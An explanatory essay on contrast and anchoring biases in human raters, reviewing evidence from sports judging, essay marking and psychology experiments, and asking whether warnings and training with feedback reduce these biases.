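# Reducing contrast and anchoring effects in human raters through awareness, training and experience

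## What contrast effects and anchoring are, and how they arise

Contrast and anchoring are errors of judgement in which a score depends partly on what the judge saw beforehand. A teacher who has just read a brilliant essay may mark the next one down. An estate agent who has seen a high asking price tends to value the house higher. Psychologists had produced contrast in simple sensory judgements in the laboratory by the 1930s, and later researchers found it, or its opposite, in essay marking, Olympic scoring, price estimates and speed dating. The problem also affects AI developers, who train and test their models on ratings that people give to long runs of machine-written answers.

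Raters might resist these effects if they knew about them, were trained, or had enough experience with rating. For each remedy, we need to find out whether it removes the bias and whether it makes ratings more accurate, meaning closer to an independent measure of quality, because it can do one without the other.

A rater is a person who scores or ranks items. The target is the item being scored, and the context item is whatever the rater saw before it. Suppose the target is an average essay that deserves 6 out of 10, meaning that a large panel of careful markers, each reading it alone, would give it a mean score of 6.

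A contrast effect is a shift in a score away from the quality of a context item, such as an essay the marker has just read. For example, a marker might give a target essay 5 after reading a brilliant essay, but 7 after reading a poor one. If the marker instead gave it 7 after the brilliant essay and 5 after the poor one, the shift would be assimilation, a move towards the quality or score of the context item. Anchoring is a shift towards a number or value considered beforehand. For example, a colleague's mark of 9 on the cover sheet might raise the marker's score to 7, even if the marker has read no earlier essays.

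Anchoring shifts scores in the same direction as assimilation, and the two overlap in a long sequence because the score a marker has just given can also act as an anchor. Unlike assimilation, anchoring doesn't need an earlier item. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, in *Anchoring effect*, describe the best-known demonstration, by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in 1974. People first said whether the percentage of African nations in the UN was higher or lower than a number that appeared to come from a wheel of fortune, and then gave their own estimate. The average estimate was 45% among those who had considered a high number and 25% among those who had considered a low one. Even absurd numbers have this effect, as people who first considered whether Gandhi had lived to 140 gave higher estimates of his age.

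A colleague's mark of 9, unlike a number from a wheel, is evidence of the essay's quality. A marker who moves from 6 to 7 because a competent colleague saw merit in the essay may be making a sensible inference. The shift is an error only where the second mark is supposed to be independent.

### Why the direction varies

It is not obvious whether being judged after a strong candidate helps or hurts. In *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Sequential Judgments*, Haar (2004) recalls that he and two friends took their final oral exams on the same days, one after another, and could choose the order. They never settled whether the best of the three should go first, and tried it both ways with different results.

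Haar later tested an account that Mussweiler gave in *'Everything is relative'*. When judges compare a target with an earlier item, they gather evidence of either similarity, which moves the score towards that item, or difference, which moves it away. A quick first impression of how alike the two are determines which they look for, and they usually seem to start with similarity.

Haar asked people to act as teachers and grade two exam candidates in succession. He varied whether the first candidate was good or bad, and used a supposedly unrelated task to prime the graders to look for either similarities or differences. Those primed for similarities were more likely to assimilate the second candidate's grade to the first's, while those primed for differences were more likely to contrast the two. Assimilation was the stronger effect across his first three experiments.

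The most quoted evidence comes from sport. *Olympic medals as fruits of comparison?* (Damisch, Mussweiler and Plessner, 2006) analysed gymnastics scores from the 2004 Olympic Games and found assimilation, meaning that a gymnast who followed a high-scoring one tended to score higher. The correlation between successive scores was 0.31 (on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation) after the researchers adjusted for order of appearance, which was not random. They then ran experiments that varied how similar two gymnasts seemed, for instance by changing their apparent nationalities, and found assimilation when the two seemed similar and contrast when they did not.

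Kramer (2017), in *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores*, expected successive scores in the 2012 and 2016 finals to correlate positively. Divers in an event are of the same sex, close in age, dressed alike and often doing the same dives. A computer randomly orders the eight pairs, and 11 judges score every dive, for a total of 3,872 scores. Across whole events, successive scores correlated positively, between 0.04 and 0.29. But later rounds contain harder dives and lower scores, so neighbouring scores are similar because they come from the same round. Within single rounds, the correlation was negative in six of the eight events, from −0.19 to −0.36, and zero in the two women's events of 2016. Kramer interpreted this as a contrast effect. He suggested that judges of synchronised diving look for small differences between partners, and carry this habit over when they compare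 one pair with the next.

The diving result calls for some caution. Part of the negative correlation is arithmetic. Once the best of the eight dives in a round has gone, the remaining ones are worse on average, so even if the judges were unbiased and the order random, each score would correlate with the next at about −1/7, or −0.14. Kramer compared his figures with zero. The order also stays the same from round to round, so if a strong pair happens to follow a weak one, the coincidence repeats five or six times, and he had no separate measure of each pair's ability to correct for it. Some contrast may well remain in the men's events, but less than the raw numbers suggest. Kramer also arrived at his explanation after seeing the result, having predicted the opposite from the similarity account.

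Kramer also discusses Rotthoff's study of the 2009 World Artistic Gymnastics Championships, which found no effect of the preceding score in either direction. So one study of elite sport has found assimilation, one has found contrast and one has found neither. The evidence that similarity matters comes mainly from the experiments, where researchers set the degree of similarity themselves instead of guessing at it afterwards.

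Findings on essay marking are similarly split. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* (Zhao, Andersson and colleagues, 2017) reports that nearly all the early experiments found contrast. In one, college students gave the same mediocre essays significantly higher scores after poor essays than after good ones. The raters in those studies were mostly untrained and scored few essays. When Zhao and colleagues examined 146,727 scores from a real Chinese university entrance examination, they found assimilation. They attribute this partly to the similarity of the essays, which were all about the same set of pictures, and partly to routine, since the 88 markers worked intensively for five days and may have lacked the energy to compare one essay with another. The data cannot separate these two explanations. The mixed findings make it difficult to choose a remedy, because advice to "mark up after a strong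 essay" would help a rater prone to contrast but harm one prone to assimilation.

### A changed impression or a changed scale

A brilliant piece could lower the score of the next one, the target, in two ways. The marker might find the target duller, noticing clichés that would otherwise have slipped by, or might see it exactly as before but mean something different by "6". Bless and Schwarz (2010) divide the theories in the field along the same line. In some, context changes the standard with which people compare the target, and in others it changes their mental picture of the target itself. Theories of the first kind are better at explaining contrast, which their supporters take to be the normal outcome.

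The most precise theory of the changed standard is range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci put forward in 1965. On this theory, a rating is a compromise between where an item lies between the worst and best items in its context, and how it ranks among them. *Being paid relatively well most of the time*, a paper on satisfaction with pay, has the formula in its usual form:

J = w × R + (1 − w) × F

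J is the judgement, on a scale from 0 to 1. R, the range value, is the item's distance from the lowest item divided by the distance between the lowest and highest items. F is the frequency value, which *Do Student Evaluations of University Reflect Inaccurate Beliefs or Actual Experience?* explains as the item's relative rank. With n items, F is the number of items ranked below the one being judged, divided by n − 1. The weight w sets the balance between R and F, so that only R counts when w = 1 and only F counts when w = 0.

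This example again uses the essay worth 6, placed in three invented batches of five, with w set at 0.5. Multiplying J by 9 and adding 1 gives a mark from 1 to 10.

| True quality of the five essays | R | F | J | Mark for the essay worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 8, 9, 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 4.4 |
| 2, 3, 4, 6, 10 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 6.6 |
| 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.775 | 8.0 |

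From the first batch to the second, the essay gains more than two marks, although only its rank changes and the range stays the same. In the third batch, the best essay is also gone, so the range is narrower, and the same essay looks close to excellent. Real markers have standards from earlier years, so their marks would probably shift less than these.

*Contrast Effects in Judgments of Health Hazards* (Brewer and Chapman, 2003) describes a 1978 experiment by Marsh and Parducci that shows a contrast effect in moral judgements. People rated 27 behaviours, mixed in with 29 others, on a scale from very, very bad to very, very good. The 27 got higher ratings when the others were mostly wicked. Brewer and Chapman think the extreme items had redefined the ends of the scale. If so, the ratings could have risen without people thinking any better of the 27 behaviours.

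Their own experiment suggests the opposite. They asked 295 students to rate health hazards, first extreme ones, then middling ones. Contrast appeared only when students rated both sets on the same dimension (how likely the hazard was, or how controllable), and only for the first middling hazard. A student who had redefined the scale would presumably have applied the new meaning to the second and third middling hazards too. An effect that disappears after one item looks more like the result of something briefly active in the mind, so contrast probably arises by both routes.

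What a rater can do about the bias depends on whether the context has changed only their use of the scale or their impression itself. If only the use of the scale has shifted, the marker's impression of the essay is still sound, and looking at a sample essay that defines a 6 should correct the mark. If the impression has changed, the marker can only guess how large the distortion was and add or subtract that much, which can lead to over-correction. Some psychologists explain contrast itself as over-correction. In their "set-reset" model, people notice that the context is influencing them, try to remove the influence, and take away too much. Brewer and Chapman doubt that this explains the moral judgements, since nobody could have picked out which behaviours to correct for in a mixed list of 56. In essay marking, it is obvious which essay came before, so a marker who knows about the bias could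 easily over-correct.

### Two accounts of anchoring

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment. People start from the anchor and adjust in the right direction, but stop at the first value that seems acceptable. A marker who sees a colleague's 9 and finds it too generous goes down to 8, then to 7, and stops there because 7 seems defensible. If any mark from 5 to 7 is defensible, the marker ends at the one nearest the anchor.

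Mussweiler and colleagues object that insufficient adjustment can explain anchoring only when the anchor is plainly wrong. If the number on the cover sheet is already acceptable, there is no reason to adjust, yet acceptable anchors also pull estimates. Epley and Gilovich narrowed the explanation's scope further in *Are adjustments insufficient?* (2004). They found that people adjust too little from anchors they have produced themselves and know to be wrong but close. Asked for the freezing point of vodka, for example, people may think of 0°C and work downwards. Epley and Gilovich saw no adjustment from uncertain anchors that somebody else supplied, and a colleague's mark is that kind of anchor.

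Mussweiler and Strack instead explain anchoring by selective recall, which they call "selective accessibility". To decide whether the target is above or below the anchor, people test whether it might equal the anchor, and this brings to mind facts that fit. For example, a marker who sees a mark of 9 reads the essay as a possible 9 and notices its good opening and well-chosen quotation. Those observations are then the easiest to recall when the marker gives a mark.

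Two experiments support this explanation. In one, people compared the average price of a German car with either 40,000 or 20,000 marks, then had to recognise words quickly. Those given the high figure were faster with words such as "Mercedes" and "BMW", while those given the low figure were faster with the names of cheap cars. In the other, people compared the height of the Brandenburg Gate with a number, then estimated either its height or its width. The number influenced the height estimates more, although it should have influenced both equally if the number alone caused the effect.

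Recent work challenges both accounts. In December 2025, *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, by Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, reported four studies with 898 participants. They tested a formal version of the adjustment account, which predicts that people with less time to move away from an anchor will end up closer to it. They could not confirm this and recommend giving up the current version of the model, although they still expect some other adjustment model to succeed. The test is weakened by the absence of any anchoring effect for time pressure to change in two of the four studies, which used a visual scale or a choice between two options to allow faster answers. Röseler and colleagues also cite two papers that challenge selective recall. One is a 2019 paper by Harris and colleagues on failures to replicate a key result supporting it, and the other is a 2021 paper by Bahník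 whose title states that anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value.

*Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) summarises another explanation, Frederick and Mochon's scale distortion theory, in which an anchor changes how large other numbers feel. After someone has thought about 15 pounds, 1,000 pounds seems enormous for a giraffe, so they give a lower estimate even though they imagine the giraffe to be the same size as before. This is again a change in how people use the scale, and it makes anchoring a by-product of contrast between numbers. The 2018 paper adds another cause, which is that uncertain people avoid extreme answers and so don't move far from an anchor.

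There is little doubt that anchoring occurs in the classic two-question task, but why it occurs is much less settled than textbook accounts suggest, and the cause affects which remedy is likely to work. If people adjust too little from the anchor, more time and effort should help. If they recall mainly evidence that fits the anchor, they need reasons on the other side. If the anchor makes the numbers themselves feel different, neither remedy may help much.

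### How researchers measure the bias

The cleanest method is to give the same target to different raters after different context items, with chance deciding who gets which. Any difference in the average score then comes from the context. With records from real marking or judging, researchers use a regression, a formula that they fit to many scores at once:

score(t) = b0 + b1 × score(t−1) + b2 × true quality(t)

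Here t is the position in the sequence, and b1 is the change in the current score for each extra mark in the previous score, holding the current item's quality constant. A negative b1 means contrast, and a positive b1 means assimilation.

Suppose the fit for one marker gives b0 = 1.8, b1 = −0.2 and b2 = 0.9. An essay worth 6 gets 1.8 − 1.8 + 5.4 = 5.4 if the previous score was 9, and 1.8 − 0.6 + 5.4 = 6.6 if it was 3. The order alone changes the score by 1.2 marks. For a marker with b0 = −0.6, b1 = +0.2 and the same b2, the essay gets 6.6 after a 9 and 5.4 after a 3.

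The same formula shows why bias and accuracy need separate tests. A marker who gives every essay a 6 has b1 = 0 and so shows no contrast effect, but b2 is also 0 because the marks don't distinguish good essays from bad ones. A remedy that makes raters timid, so that they bunch their scores in the middle, can therefore seem to work because it reduces bias, even though it also reduces accuracy.

True quality is hard to measure because the measure can't use the score under study. Zhao and colleagues used each student's results on the rest of the English test, including a second essay. Instead of the single previous score, they used the share of high marks among the marker's last nine. Going from none to nine high marks raised the expected score by 1.8 points on a 20-point scale, but such runs are very rare. A more common change, from one high mark to four, raised it by about 0.6 points, or 13%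 of a standard deviation.

When essays are marked in random order, an essay's quality has no systematic link with the previous score, so b1 comes out about right even if the measure of quality is rough. If a class's essays are instead sorted by ability and the formula leaves out quality, b1 will be positive even for a marker with no bias. Random order does not remove a marker's bias, however. As Kramer points out in an article for The Conversation, it only stops any one competitor from having a better chance of a favourable place in the order.

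Contrast and assimilation can operate together, which also complicates the interpretation of b1. In *Sequential biases on subjective judgments*, people rated the attractiveness of faces one after another. Their ratings moved towards the previous rating, by 0.21 units for each unit that it lay above average, but away from the attractiveness of the previous face. A formula that includes only the previous score combines the two effects. If assimilation to the previous score is +0.2, contrast with the previous item is −0.4, and scores follow quality closely, the estimate is −0.2. A remedy that removed only the assimilation would then double the apparent contrast to −0.4.

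The other complication is a performance's position in the series. Unkelbach and Memmert (2014), in *Serial-Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments*, argue that judges avoid extreme marks early in a series to keep them available for later performances. In one experiment, judges scored a single gymnastics performance as bad, average or good. Among those who expected no more performances, 57% chose one of the two extreme categories, compared with 25% of those who expected to judge eight. Neither group had seen an earlier performance, so contrast cannot explain the difference. In field data, however, this effect of position can be mistaken for a sequence effect unless the analyst also allows for position.

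### When comparison is legitimate

Some tasks require raters to be influenced by earlier items. A panel that must choose the best of twelve candidates has to compare them, and a candidate rightly looks worse beside a stronger field. A rater who has no standard yet also has to learn one from the material, as when a new marker without guidelines revises their sense of a "good" essay during the first ten. In *Early impressions count*, Zhang, Kemp and Grace (2026) had people sort numbers or arc segments into five ordered categories without telling them what range to expect. How people used the categories after five or ten items often persisted to the thirtieth, and the researchers conclude that about ten random items are enough for five usable categories.

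A judgment against a fixed standard has to mean the same thing regardless of who was assessed before. This applies to exam grades that students will take to other schools and employers, and to ratings against written criteria. Haar argues that grades can have an absolute meaning only if the same rules apply to every candidate, and that any systematic influence from an earlier candidate is therefore bias.

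Even when the purpose is to rank items, raters have no reason to give extra weight to the one they have just seen. The Chinese examination ranked students for university places, and a point or two near the top could decide who got in. The relevant comparison was with all 67,500 essays, but the marks were influenced by the nine essays read just before.

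## Warning raters about the bias

The easiest remedy is to warn raters about the bias. An examination board can tell its markers in one sentence that a brilliant essay tends to lower the mark of the next one, and ask them to guard against this. By 1994 psychologists had tried warnings against many kinds of bias, and Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke reviewed the results. In a passage that Econlib (2010) quotes, they report that awareness removed the bias in some studies, while in others people corrected too little, corrected too much, or did not change their answers at all.

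Wilson and Brekke also set out what a judge needs to escape an unwanted influence, and *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996) restates the conditions. The judge must be aware of the bias, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over the response to correct it. A warning can make raters aware of the bias and can give its direction if the writer knows it, but it can hardly ever give its size.

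### What the judge has to know

Most people already believe that contrast affects judgment, which helps with awareness. Vaughn and Weary (2003), in *Causal Uncertainty and Correction of Judgments*, asked 29 students how being in their dream holiday spot would affect their opinion of an ordinary place. The mean answer was −2.34 on a scale from −4 (less pleasant) to +4 (more pleasant). A marker who has just read a brilliant essay also knows which essay might bias the next mark.

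People are much less willing to believe that an irrelevant number affects them. In one experiment, Wilson and colleagues gave students an "ID number" between 1928 and 1935, had them check some feature of it, such as the colour of the ink, and then asked how many physicians the local phone book listed. Of the students who got a number, 79% said it had no effect on their answer. Their mean estimate was 322, compared with 221 among students who saw no number.

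Incentives for accuracy are easy to offer but seem to do little to reduce anchoring. Wilson and colleagues offered 58 students a chance to win dinner for two by giving the most accurate answer. They found no sign that the prize reduced anchoring, although a study this small could have missed a modest effect. Chapman and Johnson (2000), in *Incorporating the Irrelevant*, count three studies in which incentives failed to reduce anchoring and one in which they reduced it marginally.

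*The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment* (Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson, 2010) attributes this failure to uncertainty about which way to adjust from the anchor. Suppose someone considers whether a buffalo has more than 500,000 hairs, then guesses 520,000. Offering them money for accuracy gives them no reason to go higher, because they may have adjusted in the wrong direction. If the anchor had been 10 hairs, they would have known the answer was far higher and kept adjusting upward. In the experiments, motivation widened the gap between anchor and estimate when people were sure of the direction, but not when they were unsure. This held whether the experimenter supplied the anchor or participants came up with it themselves.

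A marker who sees a colleague's 7 on the cover sheet is usually unsure whether the essay deserves more or less, and so wouldn't know which way to adjust if advised to "move away from the anchor". Advice about contrast is clearer, since markers would raise the mark after a strong essay and lower it after a weak one, but it would have misled the Chinese examination markers, who showed assimilation.

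The size of the bias is the hardest thing for a marker to know. To work it out, they would need to know what mark they would have given without reading the previous essay, and if they knew that, they could give that mark.

Raters only partly meet the condition of control, because they can write down any mark they like but may not be able to form a fresh judgement. *Awareness of the influence as a determinant of assimilation versus contrast* (Strack, Schwarz and colleagues, 1993) describes two ways to correct a judgement. Judges can set aside the tainted information and judge again from what is left, or they can keep the judgement and adjust their answer to compensate. Judging again requires evidence unaffected by the context. A marker who suspects that a colleague's 9 has drawn attention to an essay's strengths can reread the essay, but will still have the 9 in mind, and so can only adjust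 the mark by guesswork.

Correcting for a bias also takes effort. Wilson and colleagues describe a 1995 study by Gilbert, Giesler and Morris in which people could discount an irrelevant comparison between their own performance and someone else's if they had the motivation and mental capacity. Markers may be short of both by the fifth day of an examination.

### Correcting by a theory of the bias

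The flexible correction model, developed by Richard Petty and Duane Wegener in the 1990s, describes what people do when they try to meet these conditions. They look for a possible source of bias, and when they find one, they form a theory of its direction and size. They then adjust their judgement accordingly, if they are willing and able. They never get to compare the theory with the actual bias, so two markers with opposite theories about its direction will move their marks in opposite directions after the same warning.

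People can at least be right about the direction of a contrast effect. Petty and Wegener (1993), in *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, used a context that participants expected to produce contrast, and it did. Other participants, when asked to correct for the context, moved their ratings towards the context items. A further experiment indicated that this shift was more than a change in how participants used the words of the scale.

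People who correct for a bias in the right direction can still correct too much. Petty, Wegener and White (1998), in a later paper also called *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, had 56 students at Ohio State University read a speech in favour of compulsory examinations for final-year students. The speaker had earlier either praised them or insulted them in comparison with students at the University of Michigan, a rival. Some students read carefully because the speech said the exams might start the next year. Others had less reason to care because the exams were ten years off, and they also had to remember a seven-digit number.

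The researchers then measured support for the exams on a scale from −16 to +16. Without a warning, the distracted readers gave 12.14 after the likeable speaker and 6.00 after the dislikeable one. The careful readers gave 9.00 and 8.43, so they had almost no bias to correct. Other students first read a warning not to let their feelings about the speaker influence them. Across both groups of readers, support was 3.4 points higher for the likeable speaker without the warning and 2.4 points lower with it. The careful readers also corrected, and Petty and colleagues conclude that this created a bias where there had been none.

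Each of the eight groups had only about seven students, so the size of the reversal is very uncertain. The researchers also set aside the students tested after Michigan's football team had beaten Ohio State's, which ended Ohio State's hopes of a national championship. The instruction had no effect on those students, who reported making less effort to ignore their feelings about the speaker. Petty and colleagues suggest that people may not correct for a dislike they consider justified. This explanation is reasonable, but the overcorrection still appeared in only part of the data.

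Their first experiment, with 120 students, is more useful for judging accuracy. Half the students read strong arguments for the exams, and half read weak ones. A similar instruction removed the effect of the speaker, even slightly reversing it, but the gap in support between strong and weak arguments stayed about the same. The warning therefore changed the bias without making the students better or worse at telling good arguments from bad.

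People can overcorrect without any instruction to correct. Strack and colleagues had students listen to tones and write down words, some of which meant either "friendly" or "dishonourable". The students then read about Thomas, a research assistant who passed exam questions to a friend in trouble, and rated how likeable he was on a nine-point scale. The ratings showed assimilation, with 6.10 from students who had written the friendly words and 4.95 from those who had written the dishonourable ones. Other students answered four questions that reminded them of the word task before rating Thomas. The effect reversed, with ratings of 5.60 after the friendly words and 6.95 after the dishonourable ones.

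Strack and colleagues had not predicted the reversal. They also asked the students to describe Thomas in a sentence, and two judges scored how favourable each description was. On this measure the reminder removed the effect almost exactly, with scores of 2.55 and 2.57 out of 5. In the same session, the students seem to have corrected by about the right amount in their descriptions but too much in their numerical ratings, where accuracy matters more to anyone who collects ratings.

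Of these experiments, Vaughn and Weary's test of a mild warning against contrast is the closest to a rater's situation. They asked 195 students to think about the Bahamas, Hawaii and Jamaica and then rate the weather in Indianapolis, Kansas City and Des Moines. Half the students also read a request to adjust for anything that might have "an unwanted influence" on their ratings. The warning raised ratings only among students who, on a questionnaire, expressed strong doubts about their ability to understand why things happen, and these students did not overcorrect. Among the most self-assured students, those who were warned gave slightly lower ratings, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

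Vaughn and Weary took their warning from an earlier study, which reported that a blunter warning worked for everybody. That study deserves little weight because its first author, Diederik Stapel, was later found to have fabricated data in other work. Researchers in the 1970s who warned people about contrast in job interviews had little success.

### Warnings against anchors

Wilson and colleagues ran the most thorough test of warnings against anchoring, asking 408 students the same question about physicians in the phone book. One of the nine groups saw no anchor. The other eight got an ID number and compared it with the number of physicians. Seven of these eight were also warned that a number in people's heads can influence their later answers, and were asked to "please be careful not to have this contamination effect happen to you".

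The warnings differed in content and timing. One did not give the direction of the bias, one wrongly said that large numbers lower people's estimates, and the others correctly said that large numbers raise them. Some students read the warning before they saw the number, and others read it just after they had copied the number down, after the comparison, or only after they had given an estimate, which they could then change.

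| What the students saw | Mean estimate of physicians |
|---|---|
| No anchor | 219 |
| Anchor, after a warning with the wrong direction | 641 |
| Anchor, after a general warning with the right direction | 487 |
| Anchor, after a warning with the right direction that mentioned the ID number | 539 |
| Anchor, with that same warning just after the number | 501 |

All eight groups with an anchor gave significantly higher estimates than the group without one. Even students who were told the right direction of the bias gave estimates more than double those of students who had seen no number. The warnings had some effect, since people told the right direction gave lower estimates than people told the wrong one. Those who got the warning last had already given a mean estimate of 745, which they then lowered, but not by enough. Wilson and colleagues think this undercorrection happens because people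 don't believe that an arbitrary number could have influenced them much. Chapman and Johnson mention another failed warning, in a 1981 study by Quattrone and colleagues.

Epley and Gilovich thought warnings might work for self-generated anchors, like the 0°C in the vodka question. If people stop adjusting too early because they aren't trying hard enough, a warning should make them adjust further. It should not help with supplied anchors, since on this account people don't adjust from those at all. They reported this pattern in *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring* (2005). In the experiment on warnings, 48 participants at a large train station near Boston each answered six questions of each kind.

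Smith and Norris, in *Forewarning Does Not Increase Adjustment From Self-Generated Anchors*, repeated an earlier forewarning experiment three times, with 207 students online, 195 students in a laboratory and 197 local residents. Their warning described an estate agent who values a house by thinking first of the last one she assessed, and asked participants to adjust enough to give the most accurate estimate they could. For self-generated anchors, warned participants adjusted slightly more in one sample, slightly less in another and about the same in the third. Over all three samples, which together were 12 times the size of the original, the warning had no reliable effect for either self-generated or supplied anchors.

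Other attempts to reduce anchoring by warning people about it have also failed. *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects* (Röseler, Bögler and colleagues, 2024) reports three replications with 657 participants in total. Anchoring was robust, but the replications found no evidence that a warning changed it for either kind of anchor. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists another failed attempt by Kroworsch and colleagues in 2021.

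The original result was probably a false positive, and no positive result was ever found for supplied anchors, such as a colleague's mark. However, most of this evidence comes from general-knowledge questions, which people had to answer from memory. A marker can check an essay against written criteria, so a warning that tells them to do this might help more than one that only asks them to be careful, but these experiments did not test that.

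### Seeing the bias in other people

After the experiment on warnings, Wilson and colleagues asked the students how much the ID number had influenced their own answers and other people's. On a nine-point scale, where 5 meant no effect and higher numbers meant it had raised the answer, the averages were 5.23 for themselves and 5.53 for others. Students warned after the comparison, or after their first estimate, rated the effect on others at about 6. The students had accepted the warning as a fact about people in general, but none of the warnings changed how much they thought the number had influenced their own answers.

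Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross named this pattern the "bias blind spot" in 2002, after finding that people rated themselves as less prone than others to a range of biases. Some participants who had rated themselves as better than average then read a description of that bias and still insisted that their ratings were accurate. The usual explanation is that people judge whether others are biased by their behaviour and by general ideas about human nature, but judge themselves by looking inward for signs of bias. An anchor leaves no such signs, so they conclude that they were objective.

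Trying hard may even strengthen that conclusion. In the experiment with the dinner prize, students who could win it for the question about physicians thought that the anchor had influenced them less than it influenced others, while students who could win it only for a different question thought the opposite. The anchor had raised estimates in both groups. Only 22 people answered the questions about the anchor's influence, so the finding is only suggestive.

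Asking raters whether the previous item influenced them is therefore a poor check. In the warning experiment, students who reported no influence still gave a mean estimate of 365, compared with 219 among those who had seen no number. Markers might be more convinced by their own records, such as two marks they gave the same essay on different days, once after a strong essay and once after a weak one. The blind spot may matter less for contrast effects, since people readily accept that a tropical holiday makes home look drab, but they may be less ready to accept that a good essay has affected their marking.

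### When the direction is known but the size is not

Suppose an examination board finds that its markers show contrast, and tells them so. The marker from the earlier example, whose score falls by 0.2 for each extra mark in the previous score, gives the essay worth 6 a mark of 5.4 after a 9 and 5.8 after a 7. From the board's warning, this marker can tell that they should mark up after a stronger essay, but not by how much.

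| Previous score | No correction | Add 0.5 | Add 1 | Add 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5.4 | 5.9 | 6.4 | 7.4 |
| 7 | 5.8 | 6.3 | 6.8 | 7.8 |

After the 9, adding 0.5 corrects too little but removes most of the error. Adding 1 corrects too much but still leaves the mark closer to 6 than it was before. Adding 2 makes the error more than twice as large as the original one. In general, a correction in the right direction improves a mark if it is less than twice the size of the bias. After a 9, adding anything below 1.2 therefore helps, but after a 7 the bias is only 0.2, so even adding 0.5 does slight harm.

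Markers who can give only whole marks have even less room to correct, because their smallest correction is 1, which helps only if the bias is larger than 0.5. For this marker and this essay, the bias is that large only when the previous score was above 8.5. A marker who adds a mark whenever the previous essay was a little better will do harm more often than good, unless exceptional essays are very common.

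A warning can also remove the bias on average without making the marks more accurate. Without a warning, four such markers who each read the essay worth 6 after one worth 9 would all give it 5.4. If the board warns them, and two ignore the warning while the other two add 1.2, the marks will be 5.4, 5.4, 6.6 and 6.6. The average mark is now 6, so an experimenter who compared only averages would report that the warning had eliminated contrast. But every marker is still wrong by 0.6, and the student's mark now depends on who read the essay. If three had ignored the warning and the fourth had added 2.4, the average mark would again be 6, but the average error would have risen from 0.6 to 0.9.

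The board would do best to ask markers for a small correction, and only after exceptional essays. It could choose a sensible amount if it had estimated the bias from its own records, but it could then also adjust the marks itself, so markers would not have to correct for the bias themselves.

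## Training with practice and feedback

Markers can get some idea of how large their bias is by scoring essays that a panel has already marked and then seeing how far their marks are from the panel's. They cannot learn this from a warning. In 1973 Wexley, Sanders and Yukl tested whether this kind of practice reduces contrast effects. Their paper, *Training Interviewers to Eliminate Contrast Effects in Employment Interviews*, reports four experiments in which psychology students rated job candidates.

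In the first experiment the researchers warned the students about contrast, but the students still showed it. In the second they gave the students a preset standard and asked them to compare each applicant with that instead of with the other applicants. They called this an "anchoring procedure", using "anchor" to mean a yardstick rather than a source of bias. Contrast persisted, and it did so again in the third experiment, where they strengthened both remedies and combined them. In the fourth, an intensive workshop removed the contrast effect. Students practised rating videotaped candidates and immediately heard how accurate their ratings were.

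The failure of the preset standard is the most surprising of these results. If contrast only changes how people use the scale, a clear standard should correct it. Either the earlier candidates had changed the students' impression of the later ones, or the students didn't use the standard they were given. The workshop's success fits both explanations, because feedback could teach a rater to apply the standard or to add a point or two after a strong candidate. The workshop also differed from the other remedies in several ways, so its success does not show whether the practice, the feedback or the extra time mattered most.

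### Managers tested six months later

The students were not experienced raters, and the researchers did not check whether the training's effects lasted. Latham, Wexley and Pursell addressed both problems in *Training Managers to Minimize Rating Errors in the Observation of Behavior* (1975). They randomly assigned 60 managers from a large corporation, all of whom regularly appraised staff or chose new employees, to a workshop, a group discussion or no training, with 20 in each group.

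Both kinds of training covered four errors: contrast, halo (letting one good or bad quality influence the ratings of all the others), favouring people similar to oneself, and relying on first impressions.

The workshop lasted nine hours. In most exercises, managers watched a tape of another manager making one of the errors, rated the candidate themselves, and discussed their ratings. In the exercise on contrast effects, they read the requirements of an accountant's job and rated the résumés of two highly qualified applicants, and then the résumé of an average one. The group then discussed how earlier applicants can affect the rating of a later one. The trainer stressed rating against a fixed standard and took the managers through the procedure from the 1973 workshop.

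The group discussion lasted six hours. The trainer defined each error and gave examples. Managers then met in groups of three or four to recall examples from their own appraisals, interviews and private lives, and think of solutions. They arrived at the same solutions the workshop taught. Both groups therefore knew what the errors were and how to avoid them, but only the workshop group practised rating candidates and got feedback on their ratings.

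Six months later, the researchers tested all three groups together. To measure the contrast effect, they showed half of each group a highly qualified candidate and then an average one, and showed the other half a poorly qualified candidate and then the same average one. The managers rated each candidate on a nine-point scale, where 9 meant strongly recommending a job offer, 5 meant recommending one with reservations, and 1 meant recommending no offer.

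| Training | Average candidate after a strong one | Average candidate after a weak one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Group discussion | 3.9 | 4.6 | 0.7 |
| Workshop | 5.8 | 5.9 | 0.1 |

Before the test, the researchers told everyone, including the untrained managers, to rate each person by how acceptable they were for the job. Everyone also had a detailed job description and a list of requirements. Even with this written standard and the instruction to use it, the untrained managers' ratings shifted by 3.5 points depending on the previous candidate. The researchers estimated that contrast accounted for 44% of the variance in these ratings. This agrees with the 1973 finding that a standard alone is not enough.

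The managers in the discussion group had not practised on any candidates, but their gap was 80% smaller than that of the untrained managers. Latham and colleagues cite a similar result from a 1952 experiment by Levine and Butler. The supervisors in that experiment overrated employees in the higher job grades and underrated those in the lower ones. A lecture on the problem and its cure did not change their ratings, but supervisors who discussed the problem and agreed on a solution did change theirs.

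### How far to trust the managers' results

Each average in the table comes from only ten people. The 95% confidence interval for the workshop group's gap, based on the published figures, is about −1.8 to +2.0, so the workshop might have left a contrast effect of up to two points or turned it into assimilation. The interval for the untrained group is about 1.7 to 5.3.

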